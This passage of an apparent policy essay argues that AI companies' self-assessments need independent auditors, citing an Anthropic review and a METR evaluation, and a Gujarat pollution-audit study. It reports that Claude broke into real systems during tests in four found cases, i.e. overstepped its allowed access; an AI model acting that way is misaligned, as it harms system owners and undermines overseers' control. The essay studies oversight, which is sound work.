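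These are real sacrifices, but how much Anthropic gave up doesn't show how much risk it removed. Calvin's list also included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei set these aside as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. But that business makes up most of *a* when calculating whether Anthropic offsets its risk.

Outside assessors can correct for this bias only if they do not depend on the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much even a cooperative outsider can help. The company had searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and it found three. While gathering material for METR, it came across records the search had missed and then discovered a fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as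 serious. But Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review. It made no redactions, but a reviewer who knows a company can block publication has a reason to be gentle.

Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they visited then polluted less.
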